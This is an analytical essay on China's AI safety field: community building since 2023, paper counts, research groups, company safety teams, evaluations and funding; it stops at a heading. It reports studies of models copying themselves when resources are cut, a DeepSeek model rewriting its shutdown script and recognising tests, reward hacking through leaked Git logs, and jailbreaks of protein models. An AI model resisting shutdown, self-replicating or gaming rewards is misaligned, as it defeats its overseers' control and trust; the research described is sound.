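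Concordia's history counts against the sharp distinction Lao Mein drew between organisers and researchers. Concordia began with field-building and then hired people to do research and evaluation, so an organisation of the kind he dismissed became one of the employers he said China lacked. Its surveys don't measure how many people it has drawn into jobs elsewhere, because they count research groups in China, and a professor can start one without ever having attended a Concordia event.

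### How good was the 2023 verdict?

In a second post in May 2023, Lao Mein supported his complaint with an estimate that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists. He called this his "best guess" and did not explain how he had reached it or his count of fewer than ten alignment researchers.

He had little evidence for either figure. He had read forums whose members mostly wrote in English, and when a reader asked for links, he said he should probably "dig deeper to find native Chinese discussions". He had worked only at small companies, so he had little way of knowing what university laboratories were doing. He also ridiculed a proposal to translate *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that had brought many people to LessWrong. A reader who had left China in 2015 told him that someone had already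 translated it and that the reviews were pretty good.

One other reader had heard of Concordia Consulting but didn't recognise Anyuan (安远), its Chinese name. Another said that about ten people of varying Chinese background had been working on effective altruist field-building for a few years, with too little money and far too few capable recruits. If so, the meagre results are less surprising, since ten people can't do much in a country of China's size. The reader who had left in 2015 thought it unfair to say these organisers were merely hoping a field would emerge, and pointed out that effective altruism had been much less mainstream even in America five years earlier.

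Lao Mein's five years also began at about the time of Todd's warning. If organisers followed Todd's advice, they avoided publicity, met people privately and put off writing in Chinese until they had a community of about a hundred. A search of public forums for signs of a Chinese movement would then turn up very little, whether the private work was going well or badly, so Lao Mein's search is weak evidence that the work had failed. But the organisers can't claim much success either, because private conversations leave no record to prove it.

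Lao Mein's biggest omission was work outside effective altruism. By 2022, researchers in China were already studying robustness and interpretability, though fewer of them worked on how to specify an AI's goals. Concordia's October 2023 list included 13 key groups. If each had only two members, that would make 26 people, which is more than his highest estimate. This doesn't strictly contradict his estimate, because a professor who publishes a few safety papers doesn't have a job in AI safety. He may have been about right on the number of dedicated jobs but still have missed most of the research.

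He also missed people in government and policy, including those who built CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment dates that work to after Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, later that year. A search of English-language forums was unlikely to find such people. A reader of the second post pointed out that some big Chinese names had just signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and asked whether this changed his view of the Chinese establishment.

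In early 2023, China had hardly any jobs for people who wanted to work on alignment full-time, and effective altruist groups had not created many. That much of the "no field" verdict holds up, but it doesn't show that community-building can't work or that nobody in China was doing safety research.

### Is altruism a poor selling point?

Lao Mein attributed the failure to culture. In his second post he called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China and blamed the idea of altruism itself. He said that people there look down on both donors and volunteers, partly because many of them remember living on far less. In the comments under the first post he wrote that anyone who tried to sell him altruism probably belonged to a doomsday cult. He thought mind uploading and life extension would be easier to promote than an end to factory farming, because people found the altruism embarrassing, not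 the strange technology.

Some readers supported him with more specific explanations. One suggested that most Chinese families remember being cheated by educated people who claimed to be acting for the common good, but thought most people had nothing against altruists who don't ask for status or moral authority. On this account, people would be suspicious of a recruiter who talks about saving humanity but not of a colleague who quietly does useful work.

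Others doubted the whole picture. One reader expected Chinese people to respond well to appeals to the common good, since the Party praises contribution to society and holds up Lei Feng, a soldier famous for serving others, as a model. The reader also mentioned Leung Man-tao, a well-known broadcaster who describes a classical line about worrying before the rest of the world does as a large part of his outlook, but admitted to perhaps spending too much time with Chinese media and too little with Chinese people. Lao Mein replied that parents and teachers regularly take children aside to tell them such talk is only for show.

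A more recent essay gives Lao Mein some support. alkjash (2026), in *On Social Reality in China*, describes four ways in which China differs from the liberal, middle-class West:

- Social media, full of heavily filtered images, reaches into every corner of life.
- People care a great deal about "face", and shame is the main means of enforcing virtue.
- They tend to be deeply cynical about human nature, and they value strength and competence above kindness.
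- Nationalism grows out of a collective insecurity about past humiliation by foreign powers.

The third point is close to what Lao Mein said about altruism. But alkjash labels the essay "intuitions and anecdotes" and says they left China at the age of four and rely mostly on Chinese media and on immigrants of their parents' generation. Alkjash adds that younger people have inherited some of these attitudes and rejected others. The essay is therefore weakest on young people, the main recruits for a new research field.

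The essay also puts the differences at roughly one standard deviation on each point. If trust in other people's motives follows a bell curve with the same spread in both places, and the Chinese average is one standard deviation lower, about 16 per cent of people in China would be more trusting than the average person in alkjash's Western circle. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a cultural generalisation can be true and still matter little to a field that needs a few hundred people. It would matter more to a campaign that had to persuade the public.

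Arghya's *Retrospective case study of community building landscape* describes a small effective altruism fellowship at NYU Shanghai, a university run jointly by Chinese and American partners. Arghya started the fellowship in September 2022 and ran it for two semesters. The course lasted eight weeks, with weekly readings and discussions. After taking advice on how to operate in China, Arghya chose a neutral name, the Arete Fellowship, and kept effective altruism terms out of the advertising.

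Nine of the last 12 participants completed the course. Roughly four pledged to donate part of their income, or took a trial version of the pledge, and about three became vegetarians. One was strongly considering a career in AI safety. The numbers are small, and they are partly incomplete because the exit survey went out after the school year had ended and few people answered it. Students at an international university are also unusually receptive. Still, these students did not seem put off by altruism. More of them took a donation pledge than showed an interest in AI safety, and one participant asked for more material on AI.

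The fellowship ended for other reasons. A committee that controlled student clubs worried about foreign influence, especially the group's ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. Administrators pressed the organisers to meet off campus, work with professors or merge with an existing club. Organisers also kept leaving to study at NYU's other campuses. Some fellows wanted to carry on, but Arghya advised against it, fearing that others would misunderstand their message in a sensitive political setting, and the group stopped indefinitely.

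The anonymous group that Cooper had supported writes its own Chinese material instead of translating, and hopes to build a community of effective donors. According to Manifund, the crowdfunding site where it sought money from abroad, most of its funding came from wealthy individuals in China, so at least some rich Chinese people will pay to promote altruism. In its final report on Manifund, the group said it had held more than ten events, usually with about 50 people present, and had published a significant amount in Chinese. It gave no figures on what attendees did afterwards. Because the group set out to find donors, it would be unfair to fault it for not producing alignment researchers.

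Lao Mein's practical advice holds up better than his theory of Chinese culture. As he told his readers, people in China don't find AI safety itself strange, so there is little reason to present it there as a branch of effective altruism. People inside the movement had been uneasy about the Chinese word for altruism since 2018. But no organiser seems to have advertised the same course once as a way to do good and once as a technical qualification, then compared who applied. Without such a test, it's hard to separate dislike of altruism from the lack of jobs, official suspicion of foreign groups, and how few people had heard the pitch.

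### The new groups of 2025 and 2026

A newer community takes a more technical approach. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) describe the group behind aisafety-cn.com, which they founded, as one of the largest AI safety communities in China. It runs courses whose students often work at AI laboratories. The founders say they are on good terms with several of these companies, and they next want to check Chinese developers' training environments for flaws that encourage models to cheat.

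Lao Mein complained that effective altruist organisations preferred to hire people who would never work on making AI more capable, and that Chinese researchers found such "purity tests" offensive. A course that welcomes laboratory staff avoids this insult. It also needs fewer new jobs to have an effect, because someone who already trains models can change how they do it. But graduates may go back to product teams whose managers won't make time for safety. CMLKevin and Sun report that project leaders want their senior researchers on capabilities work, and that companies widely regard delays as too costly.

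In their announcement, the founders do not say how many members the community has, how many people have finished a course, or whether any graduates have moved into safety work. They describe themselves as a young team, and they also used the announcement to seek partners, investment and donations. Their claim about size may well be true, but a large community could consist mainly of people who once joined a chat group. A survey of graduates after six months would be cheap and give a donor much more information.

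Other projects have returned to the work that Todd wanted to postpone. alkjash credits several of them with important steps towards spreading awareness of AI safety and rationalist philosophy in China. They include Babel Translation, the Thoughts Memo account on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, and *Please Give Them a Chance*, a 2026 LessWrong post on China, rationalism and AI safety. In 2023 Lao Mein called rationality "extra baggage" that would only make AI safety harder to sell. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that effective altruism wouldn't fit in China but an adapted form of rationalism could, if it focused on topics such as forecasting and cognitive biases.

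These projects have a different theory of change from Lao Mein's. alkjash sees the new outreach as groundwork for an international pause in AI development, which would require many people to take the danger seriously. Readership is a reasonable measure for that purpose, and a translation can succeed even if nobody changes jobs. The four cultural differences are a bigger obstacle to this goal. A reader who thinks foreigners have always tried to keep China weak may see a translated argument for a pause as another attempt to do so.

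Visitors to China can now at least find an AI safety community. In 2023, Lao Mein looked for one online and found mostly expatriates. More recently, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution made a two-week trip to meet what he calls the Chinese AI safety community, which he describes in the episode *Nathan Goes to China*.

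## How large is China's safety research community now, and who employs it?

In 2023 Lao Mein guessed that fewer than ten people in China did technical alignment research. By 2026 Chinese researchers were publishing dozens of papers a month on the safety of large models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was looking for ten leading researchers to join a new alignment department. The field has clearly grown, but the number of people working in it is harder to estimate because the best statistics count papers.

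### What the paper counts show

Concordia AI publishes the main series of figures.

| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| April to about October 2023 | 6 on average | 13, under a looser rule |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | about 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes reported the later totals from the newest edition, which Concordia released on July 14, 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

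On these figures, monthly output appears to have nearly quadrupled in a little over two years, doubling about every 14 months. However, the older figures are averages over several months, while the newer ones each cover a single month. Researchers often release papers in bunches around conference deadlines, so April 2026 may have been unusually busy, but that can't explain most of the rise. If April was a third above a normal month, the normal figure would be about 43, still almost three times the 2024 average.

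The rules for which papers count are a bigger problem. In 2024 Concordia included preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, but left out most work on smaller models. It would therefore have excluded a researcher's work on how easily image classifiers can be fooled, but counted their work once they switched to chatbots. Many AI researchers made that switch during these years, so part of the growth probably comes from people who changed the models they study.

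The number of groups has a similar weakness, because a group can join the list without hiring anybody. The 2024 rule required three qualifying papers in a year, so a professor's group with two in 2024 and four in 2026 would be added under that rule. EconoTimes gives the total of 28 without the rule behind it, and Concordia has changed its rule before, so the lists may not be comparable. The increase is fairly good evidence that more teams publish regularly on safety, but not that the teams are bigger.

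It's also unclear whether safety has become a larger part of Chinese AI research. If the total number of Chinese papers on large models also quadrupled over this period, which is plausible given how quickly the subject grew, safety's share stayed the same.

Comparing China with other countries would require applying the same rules to American or British papers and deciding how to treat papers with authors in more than one country. AI Safety in China listed 13 Chinese safety papers from June to September 2025 in one issue, and at least three had co-authors at universities abroad, including Stanford and Princeton. CMLKevin and Sun, who teach safety courses to staff at Chinese AI companies, wrote in November 2026 that China sorely lacked safety talent and resources, particularly for companies in the middle of training a model.

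### What the research groups work on

Universities host 20 of the 28 key groups. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten, which would be roughly six papers in a month like April 2026.

Some of the people leading this work were already eminent by 2024. In eight of the 11 groups on Concordia's list that year, at least one senior safety author had a best-paper award or nomination from a top machine-learning conference, or ranked among the most-cited 2 per cent of scientists in their field. Concordia took this as a sign that their safety research would be good, but they may have earned these honours for other work, so the honours are better evidence of their standing. Lao Mein wanted to raise the field's prestige by paying newcomers well, but within a year of his posts, researchers who were already prestigious had begun to take up the subject.

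Yang Yaodong at Peking University, for example, has worked on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model corrects the answers of a stronger one. The idea matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Other researchers at Peking University worked with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang, Stanford and Princeton to build SafeProtein, a test for AI models that generate proteins. The team collected 429 experimentally confirmed toxins and viral proteins, then tried to make models such as ESM3 and DPLM2 reproduce them. The attacks succeeded up to 70 per cent of the time despite safety filters. Reproducing a known toxin is less dangerous than designing a new one, and an attacker would still have to make the protein in a laboratory. But known toxins are also the easiest to screen for, so safeguards may do worse on less familiar proteins.

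A team from Peking and Tsinghua universities looked for a way to make language models forget dangerous knowledge. One existing method, gradient ascent, adjusts a model so that it performs badly on the unwanted material. This mostly suppresses the knowledge, and further training can bring it back. The team instead applies a projection to the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text as the model processes it. For example, a simple projection turns both (3, 4, 5) and (3, 4, 9) into (3, 4, 0), so nobody can work out the original third number from the result. If that number carried the dangerous information, the projection has removed it.

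The method did better than the alternatives on two tests, one about natural science and one about hazardous knowledge. The team also claims that retraining can't recover what the projection erases. Two tests are limited support for such a strong claim, because an attacker might reteach the model the same facts in a form the projection doesn't catch.

Researchers at South China University of Technology worked on a related weakness of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The researchers taught a model to answer these requests with harmless but irrelevant text, so someone who asks how to build a bomb might get instructions for making coffee. If an attacker then trains this model to comply, it loses its general ability to follow instructions and is of little use to them.

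Shanghai AI Lab studied whether AI agents would copy themselves without permission. Its researchers tested 21 language models in two kinds of situation, one where the system the model was managing came under a sudden heavy load and one where someone reduced the resources the model itself was running on. They recorded how far each model went through four stages: recognising the need to act, forming an intention to replicate, making a working copy, and checking that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the models tended towards what the researchers call uncontrolled self-replication.

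That finding is less alarming when the model copies itself to meet rising demand than when it does so because someone is cutting its resources. A human engineer might well start more copies of a program in the first case, and the model's mistake would be to do so without asking. The second case looks more like resisting shutdown. A combined figure for both doesn't show this difference.

Shanghai AI Lab has also published a roughly 100-page risk assessment of some 20 Chinese and Western models. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, found the results similar to those of Western laboratories. The lab and Concordia wrote a framework for managing frontier risks, and its second version sets out "red lines" that developers should not let their models cross.

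Research has probably spread beyond Beijing and Shanghai, where most groups on the 2024 list were based. Concordia picked out 13 papers from mid-2025 for its readers, and Zhejiang University in Hangzhou contributed to four of them, more than any other institution. The count is only suggestive because Concordia chose the papers.

### How much of the research concerns severe risks?

In Concordia's counts, "frontier" describes the model under study, so a paper can qualify without addressing catastrophic risk. The 2024 collection included work on watermarking text, detecting deepfakes and aligning a model's values across languages. FLAMES, a test from Shanghai AI Lab, covers ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, is closer to what Lao Mein had in mind because it tests for power-seeking and cooperation with other AI systems. Concordia reported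 in 2024 that Chinese testers were paying more attention to such dangers, after concentrating on toxicity, bias and banned content.

Of the 13 papers from mid-2025, four deal directly with severe risks: two on dangerous proteins, one on self-replication and one on safety under "extreme threat models". The work on making models forget hazardous knowledge and a paper on agents that change in harmful ways as they learn could also count. Most of the others study how to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model, and those answers could be anything from an insult to a recipe for a nerve agent. Severe risks therefore account for roughly a third to a half of a list that Concordia chose for readers interested in frontier safety. The share among all 57 papers in April 2026 was probably lower.

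Interpretability research, which Lao Mein had recommended, was scarce in 2024. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, included papers on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the steps a model takes to reach its answers.

Government testing still focuses more on ordinary reliability. The think tank CAICT tested 15 models for hallucination and found that every one made things up more than 10 per cent of the time, ChinAI reported. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, also aimed at hallucinations and at data leaks. Customers complain about these faults, so companies would have reason to fix them even if nobody worried about losing control of AI. Someone hired to test for them works in AI *anquan* but may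 never work on alignment or on weapons.

### Safety staff in companies

CMLKevin and Sun say that, as far as they know, the main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They have an interest in a low number, because they want to place their own staff inside these companies to make up for the shortage. But many of their students work there, so they are better informed than most outsiders. Their estimate presumably leaves out the people who screen chatbots for banned content, who may be far more numerous.

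ByteDance may already have passed the upper end of that range. In October 2026 its AI laboratory, Seed, announced a new Model-Alignment & Preparedness department in an internal email to staff. According to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), Yan Lin leads it and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. Its staff will write specifications for how models should behave, train models to follow them, run safety evaluations and monitor risks. They will also try to keep AI agents within the limits users have authorised, and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Seed plans to cooperate more with outside researchers and independent evaluators.

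Some of this is reorganisation, since the members of ByteDance's existing Responsible AI team are moving to the new department. But some employees from the Chat team are moving too, which suggests that the company is shifting people from other work to safety. ByteDance Seed has also invited "10 top researchers worldwide" to join the team, as many people as Lao Mein imagined for his whole project.

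The department is easy to confuse with another that ByteDance reportedly formed two months earlier. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes that earlier unit, which grew out of a global data team and is led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. Its staff find, generate, clean and check training data, so most of them should not be counted as safety researchers, despite the word "safety" in the unit's name.

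CMLKevin and Sun want to add another kind of job by auditing the environments in which companies train their models. An environment is a set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring the answers, and Chinese developers get many of theirs from outside data suppliers. Flaws in the scoring lead to reward hacking. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through Git logs, the records of past changes to a program. For example, if a model had to fix a bug that a programmer had already fixed, and the log still contained that fix, the model could copy it and collect the reward without solving the problem.

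They propose to embed a team in each company to find and repair such flaws alongside its safety staff. They would also publish regular reports on what goes wrong, and hope to help write Chinese and international standards for safety during training. Companies have a commercial reason to accept, since a model that learns to look up answers doesn't get better at programming. But better environments also produce more capable models, which makes the safety benefit harder to judge. Auditors who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to publish its mistakes.

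### What companies test and publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm could match published safety results to a specific model for only 31 of them. Nine models, or 1.1 per cent of those reviewed, had results available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

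These figures probably make current practice look worse than it is. They go back to 2021, when the risks of large models got much less attention, and one developer can release many small variants of the same model. Companies may also test privately, and regulators clear chatbots before public release but don't publish their findings. Still, nine results in time for launch is very few. A company with five or ten safety staff could hardly write a full report on every release, but it could write one for its strongest model each year. If all nine companies had done that since the start of 2024, they would have published about 27 reports.

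Moonshot and Z.ai were among three developers that took new precautions in the second half of 2026. Moonshot made its Kimi models less useful for cyberattacks, and Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to AI Safety in China. In a staged release, a developer gives more people access to a model step by step, for instance by offering it on its own servers before publishing the weights. If early users find a serious problem, the developer can respond before publishing the weights, which it can't recall once people have downloaded them.

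DeepSeek went further by paying an outside organization, Concordia AI, to test a model and letting it publish the results. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compares the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee beforehand, so payment didn't depend on the outcome.

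The team found that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help an amateur with laboratory problems. It was less capable of covert manipulation than its predecessor.

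Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when the testers used adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps changing the request in response to the model's refusals. Guardrails, extra protections that a company runs around its model, improved resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

The finding that drew the most attention was that, in 40 per cent of the relevant cases, the model without guardrails rewrote the script that would have shut it down. With guardrails, it did so in 12 per cent. Concordia advises caution because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, including in the shutdown tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the test as a puzzle whose goal is to stay on. The 40 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often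 the model would resist shutdown in real use.

Concordia's independence also has limits. Its staff could test the model only by sending it requests and reading the replies, and an evaluator that wants further commissions has some reason to stay on good terms with its client. Concordia did publish an embarrassing result about a paying customer, which is a good sign. But if "0813" in the model's name stands for August 13, the report came out more than three months after that version, too late to influence its release.

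A week later, on December 3, DeepSeek published a policy for deciding whether to release future models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists four risk areas, which match Concordia's five except that DeepSeek combines chemical and biological risks. In each area, DeepSeek will place a new model in one of three tiers. Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) explains what each tier requires before DeepSeek may publish the weights.

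| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of an adequate margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and the committee's approval |

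DeepSeek will test its models without guardrails in all four areas before it publishes any weights. It will also approve the online service and the downloadable version separately, so a model may be safe enough for one but not the other, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy refers to red-line categories from the framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab. This is among the clearest signs so far that Chinese safety researchers influence what a leading developer says it will do.

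A weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what competitors have already released. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight rival, which puts it in L2. If another company then publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although it is just as dangerous. DeepSeek could argue that its release would then add little danger, since attackers would already have something better. But if every company reasons this way, the level of danger that counts as normal can keep rising.

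The policy also sorts models by what they can do, although DeepSeek acknowledges that a model's inclinations matter too. V4 Pro 0813 would presumably have been in L1, despite its behaviour in the shutdown tests. Liu doubts that companies will stick to their own rules once safety conflicts with profit.

Chinese developers generally seem to have made more progress against misuse than against loss of control. Concordia runs a platform that regularly tests leading models, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This fits the commercial pressure on developers, since customers and regulators notice when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon but seldom see a model tamper with a shutdown script.

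### Is AI safety now a career in China?

By a rough calculation, about 130 to 370 people might have such a career, minus some counted twice. This assumes that the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's review each have 5 to 10 safety staff (45 to 90 people) and that the 28 key groups each have 3 to 10 people who spend most of their time on safety (84 to 280). The group sizes are only a guess, and many of these people would be students or would work on topics other than alignment. Even so, the low end is several times the 10 to 20 safety jobs that Lao Mein estimated in 2023.

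The best of these jobs seem to pay well. ByteDance has advertised for a researcher in the new department at a base salary of $254,400 to $588,000 a year, plus possible bonuses and shares. The advertisement mentions an American pension plan and rules for applicants in Los Angeles, so it doesn't show what the company pays in Beijing or Shanghai. Seed has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States, and if it fills most of the ten places abroad, the department will do little for careers in China.

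According to the advertisement, ByteDance's researchers would design training that reduces deception and reward hacking, build models that oversee other models, and turn real failures into experiments. The company prefers applicants who have studied subjects such as interpretability and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check themselves). Chinese doctoral students who choose one of these topics can now point to a large employer that lists it in a job advertisement.

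ByteDance also requires applicants to have "a genuine commitment to advancing safety alongside capabilities". Haas thought shared values of this kind kept experts honest. But an employer can't easily check whether a commitment is genuine, and the wording makes clear that the company expects its safety researchers to support more capable models.

People outside large institutions have far fewer options. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argued that independent safety researchers in China have few established full-time roles, largely because of how money reaches the field. Concordia is an exception, and its work for DeepSeek suggests some demand for outside evaluators. ChinAI reported that CAICT has also invited companies to register their models for safety tests and receive certificates. This could create more testing work, though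 perhaps mostly on reliability.

A strong machine-learning researcher can now make a career of AI safety in China, if a leading university, a state-backed laboratory or one of a few companies will hire them. It will take longer to learn whether it is a good career, which depends partly on whether safety staff are promoted as often as colleagues who make models more capable. ByteDance's department was less than two months old at the start of December 2026. If its researchers are still there in three years, rather than back on product teams, students will have a much better reason to follow them.

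## Who pays for safety research in China?

Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and companies employ most of the country's safety researchers, and seem to pay them largely from general AI budgets. The state has reserved only small grants for safety. Chinese donors have given little traceable money, and foreign foundations have mostly paid for translation, events and the study of China from abroad. Lao Mein expected donors' money to come first and researchers to follow, so the dates of these payments matter as much as the amounts.

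### State grants

At the end of 2023, Concordia AI had found no major state investment in safety research, either in grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) or in government plans and pilot projects, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studied interpretability, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't find enough funding, especially from industry.

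The state had announced a grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI that December. By May 2024 Concordia had found three relevant NSFC calls, including the first on value alignment. *The State of AI Safety in China* gives these amounts.

| Money in the call | Research directions that include safety | Safety topics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million yuan in total (about $400,000) | 2 of 6 | Aligning large models' values; automated evaluation |
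| 20 million yuan in total (about $2.8 million) | 1 of 11 | Poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, adversarial attacks, fairness, reliability |
| 2.6 million yuan per project (about $360,000), with the telecoms company China Unicom | 1 of 19 | Value alignment and bias in speech-synthesis models |

If each of the first two calls divided its money equally among its directions, and the third paid for one project on speech models, safety would receive 1 million, 1.8 million and 2.6 million yuan respectively, or about $750,000 altogether. That is roughly what Lao Mein thought ten PhDs would cost for a year. But only the 1 million yuan from the first call is clearly for aligning general-purpose models, and a university would probably spread a grant over several years.

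Later calls under the NSFC's major programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI include much work that has little to do with safety, despite the programme's name. CSET's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, a translation of the call, describes basic research on large generative models and brain-inspired systems, along with uses of AI in physics, biology, health and materials science. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists directions for the following year, such as neural networks with built-in geometric symmetry. Such a network can treat a molecule as the same object however someone rotates it, which helps chemists but doesn't reveal whether a chatbot is deceiving its user. An interpretability researcher might still win a grant under this programme, but would compete with people who want to simulate materials.

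Another recent NSFC call supports AI for scientific discovery, including work on fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes the individual grants as relatively modest but part of a systematic effort. The state can use many small grants to direct researchers towards a subject, but it has done much less of this for safety, at least in the calls these sources describe.

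The NSFC also pays its grants through host institutions, mainly universities and research institutes. A professor at Tsinghua can apply for the grants described above, but a small independent group would have to find a host first.

### Cities and state-backed laboratories

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu all introduced measures in 2023 to promote large models or artificial general intelligence. Some call for research on aligning such systems with human intentions, and Beijing's also call for safety benchmarks. Concordia found that city policies mainly aim to speed up development. They may have encouraged laboratories to take on safety projects, but a policy can call for research without funding it, and Concordia gives no funding amounts.

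State-backed laboratories can pay for safety work without a special grant. A researcher at Shanghai AI Lab who spends two days a week on a safety benchmark draws the same salary and uses the same computers on those days as on the other three. The lab co-authored about a tenth of the safety papers in Concordia's latest count, so its spending on safety is probably substantial, though no donation or grant figure would include it.

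Tax relief could become another form of state support. By spring 2024, Chinese legal scholars had published two draft AI laws, and their proposals included tax credits for research or equipment for "safety governance". Such a credit would help a profitable company but not a small non-profit with no tax to pay. It would also give companies a reason to count content filters as safety equipment. Experts were still producing draft AI laws in October 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter.

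### Calls for a fixed share

In November 2023, several leading Chinese figures proposed reserving a minimum share of AI resources for safety:

- Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, suggested 10 per cent of capital.
- Lee Kai-Fu, a former president of Google China who had just founded an AI company, suggested at least a fifth of researchers.
- Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, and the policy scholar Xue Lan signed an international call for a third of spending on AI research and development.

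No Chinese ministry, city or company appears to have adopted any of these figures. Lee's rule would require a laboratory with 200 researchers to have 40 working on safety. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of the main companies has at most ten people working on safety, which would satisfy the rule only in a laboratory with 50 or fewer researchers.

One of the NSFC calls comes close to Zhang's tenth, since one direction in 11 is about 9 per cent. But that is the share of a single call, and a funder can reach any percentage by choosing a small enough total. A rule covering all the NSFC's AI spending would be much harder to meet, and officials would first have to decide what counts as safety. If they counted everything under *anquan*, they might reach a tenth by adding up existing work on data security and banned content.

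The proposals show that eminent people wanted more safety funding when there was very little. They are weaker evidence that these people were willing to give up anything for it, since Lee's company could have adopted the rule he proposed without waiting for the government.

### Companies

Companies can easily outspend the state's safety grants. If ByteDance fills the ten places in its new alignment department at the base salaries it has advertised, it will pay $2.5 million to $5.9 million a year. One researcher at the top of that scale would earn more than the NSFC offered in its entire 3-million-yuan funding call. But salaries in Beijing may be lower.

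Other corporate claims are harder to interpret. Ant Group, the financial technology company, says it devotes a substantial part of its AI research resources to ethics. Ethics could include fraud detection, privacy or staff training. Concordia described corporate ethics work in 2024 as largely a "black box".

Some companies also pay outsiders, as DeepSeek did when it commissioned tests from Concordia. This helps organisations that can sell a finished report. A researcher who wants to spend three years studying how deception arises in a model would have nothing to sell during that time, and might still have nothing to sell at the end.

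### Why Chinese donors give so little

Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk on October 5, 2026, that independent safety groups have "basically no money". According to EconoTimes' summary, he attributes this mainly to limited philanthropy for this kind of work and to non-profit rules that favour people inside established institutions. Companies that sell safety services can avoid both problems, but only if customers will pay.

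Corvino also points out that modern Chinese philanthropy is young. It expanded after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and the country passed its first Charity Law in 2016. Donors who began by helping earthquake victims may be used to paying for schools and medical care, where they can see the results. Alignment research is hard to pitch to them, although wealthy Chinese donors have supported at least one group that promotes effective giving.

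China has plenty of charitable money overall. In *Giving China 2024*, Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the research organisation Yishan Data estimated that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023. Companies gave 115.6 billion of this and individuals 33.9 billion. Scientific research received 14.6 billion, just under a tenth of the total.

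We can't tell from these figures whether safety groups are poor, because "scientific research" could include anything from cancer biology to astronomy. Even a generous safety programme would barely change the total. A donor who paid ten researchers $100,000 each would spend about 7 million yuan a year, roughly one part in 2,000 of all donations to research. The estimate also leaves out what companies spend on their own laboratories, and it describes 2023, when the field was much smaller. Chinese companies provide three-quarters of donations, so the most we can conclude is that a few of them could fund the entire field if they wanted to.

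China's Charity Law allows registered charities to pay for alignment research, because Article 3 includes the promotion of science among charitable purposes. Raising the money is harder for a new charity, which must be registered for a year before it can apply for the official qualification needed to collect donations from the public. Until then, it can ask a limited circle, such as its founders, board and members, or work with a charity that already has the qualification. A team that registers as a company avoids these steps but can't raise charitable donations from the public by itself.

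An amendment to China's Charity Law that took effect in September 2024 added a statement to Article 4 that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. This may make a cautious donor prefer a university or a state-approved foundation to an unknown group with foreign ties, though it doesn't forbid research on loss of control over AI.

### What the law requires of foreign funders

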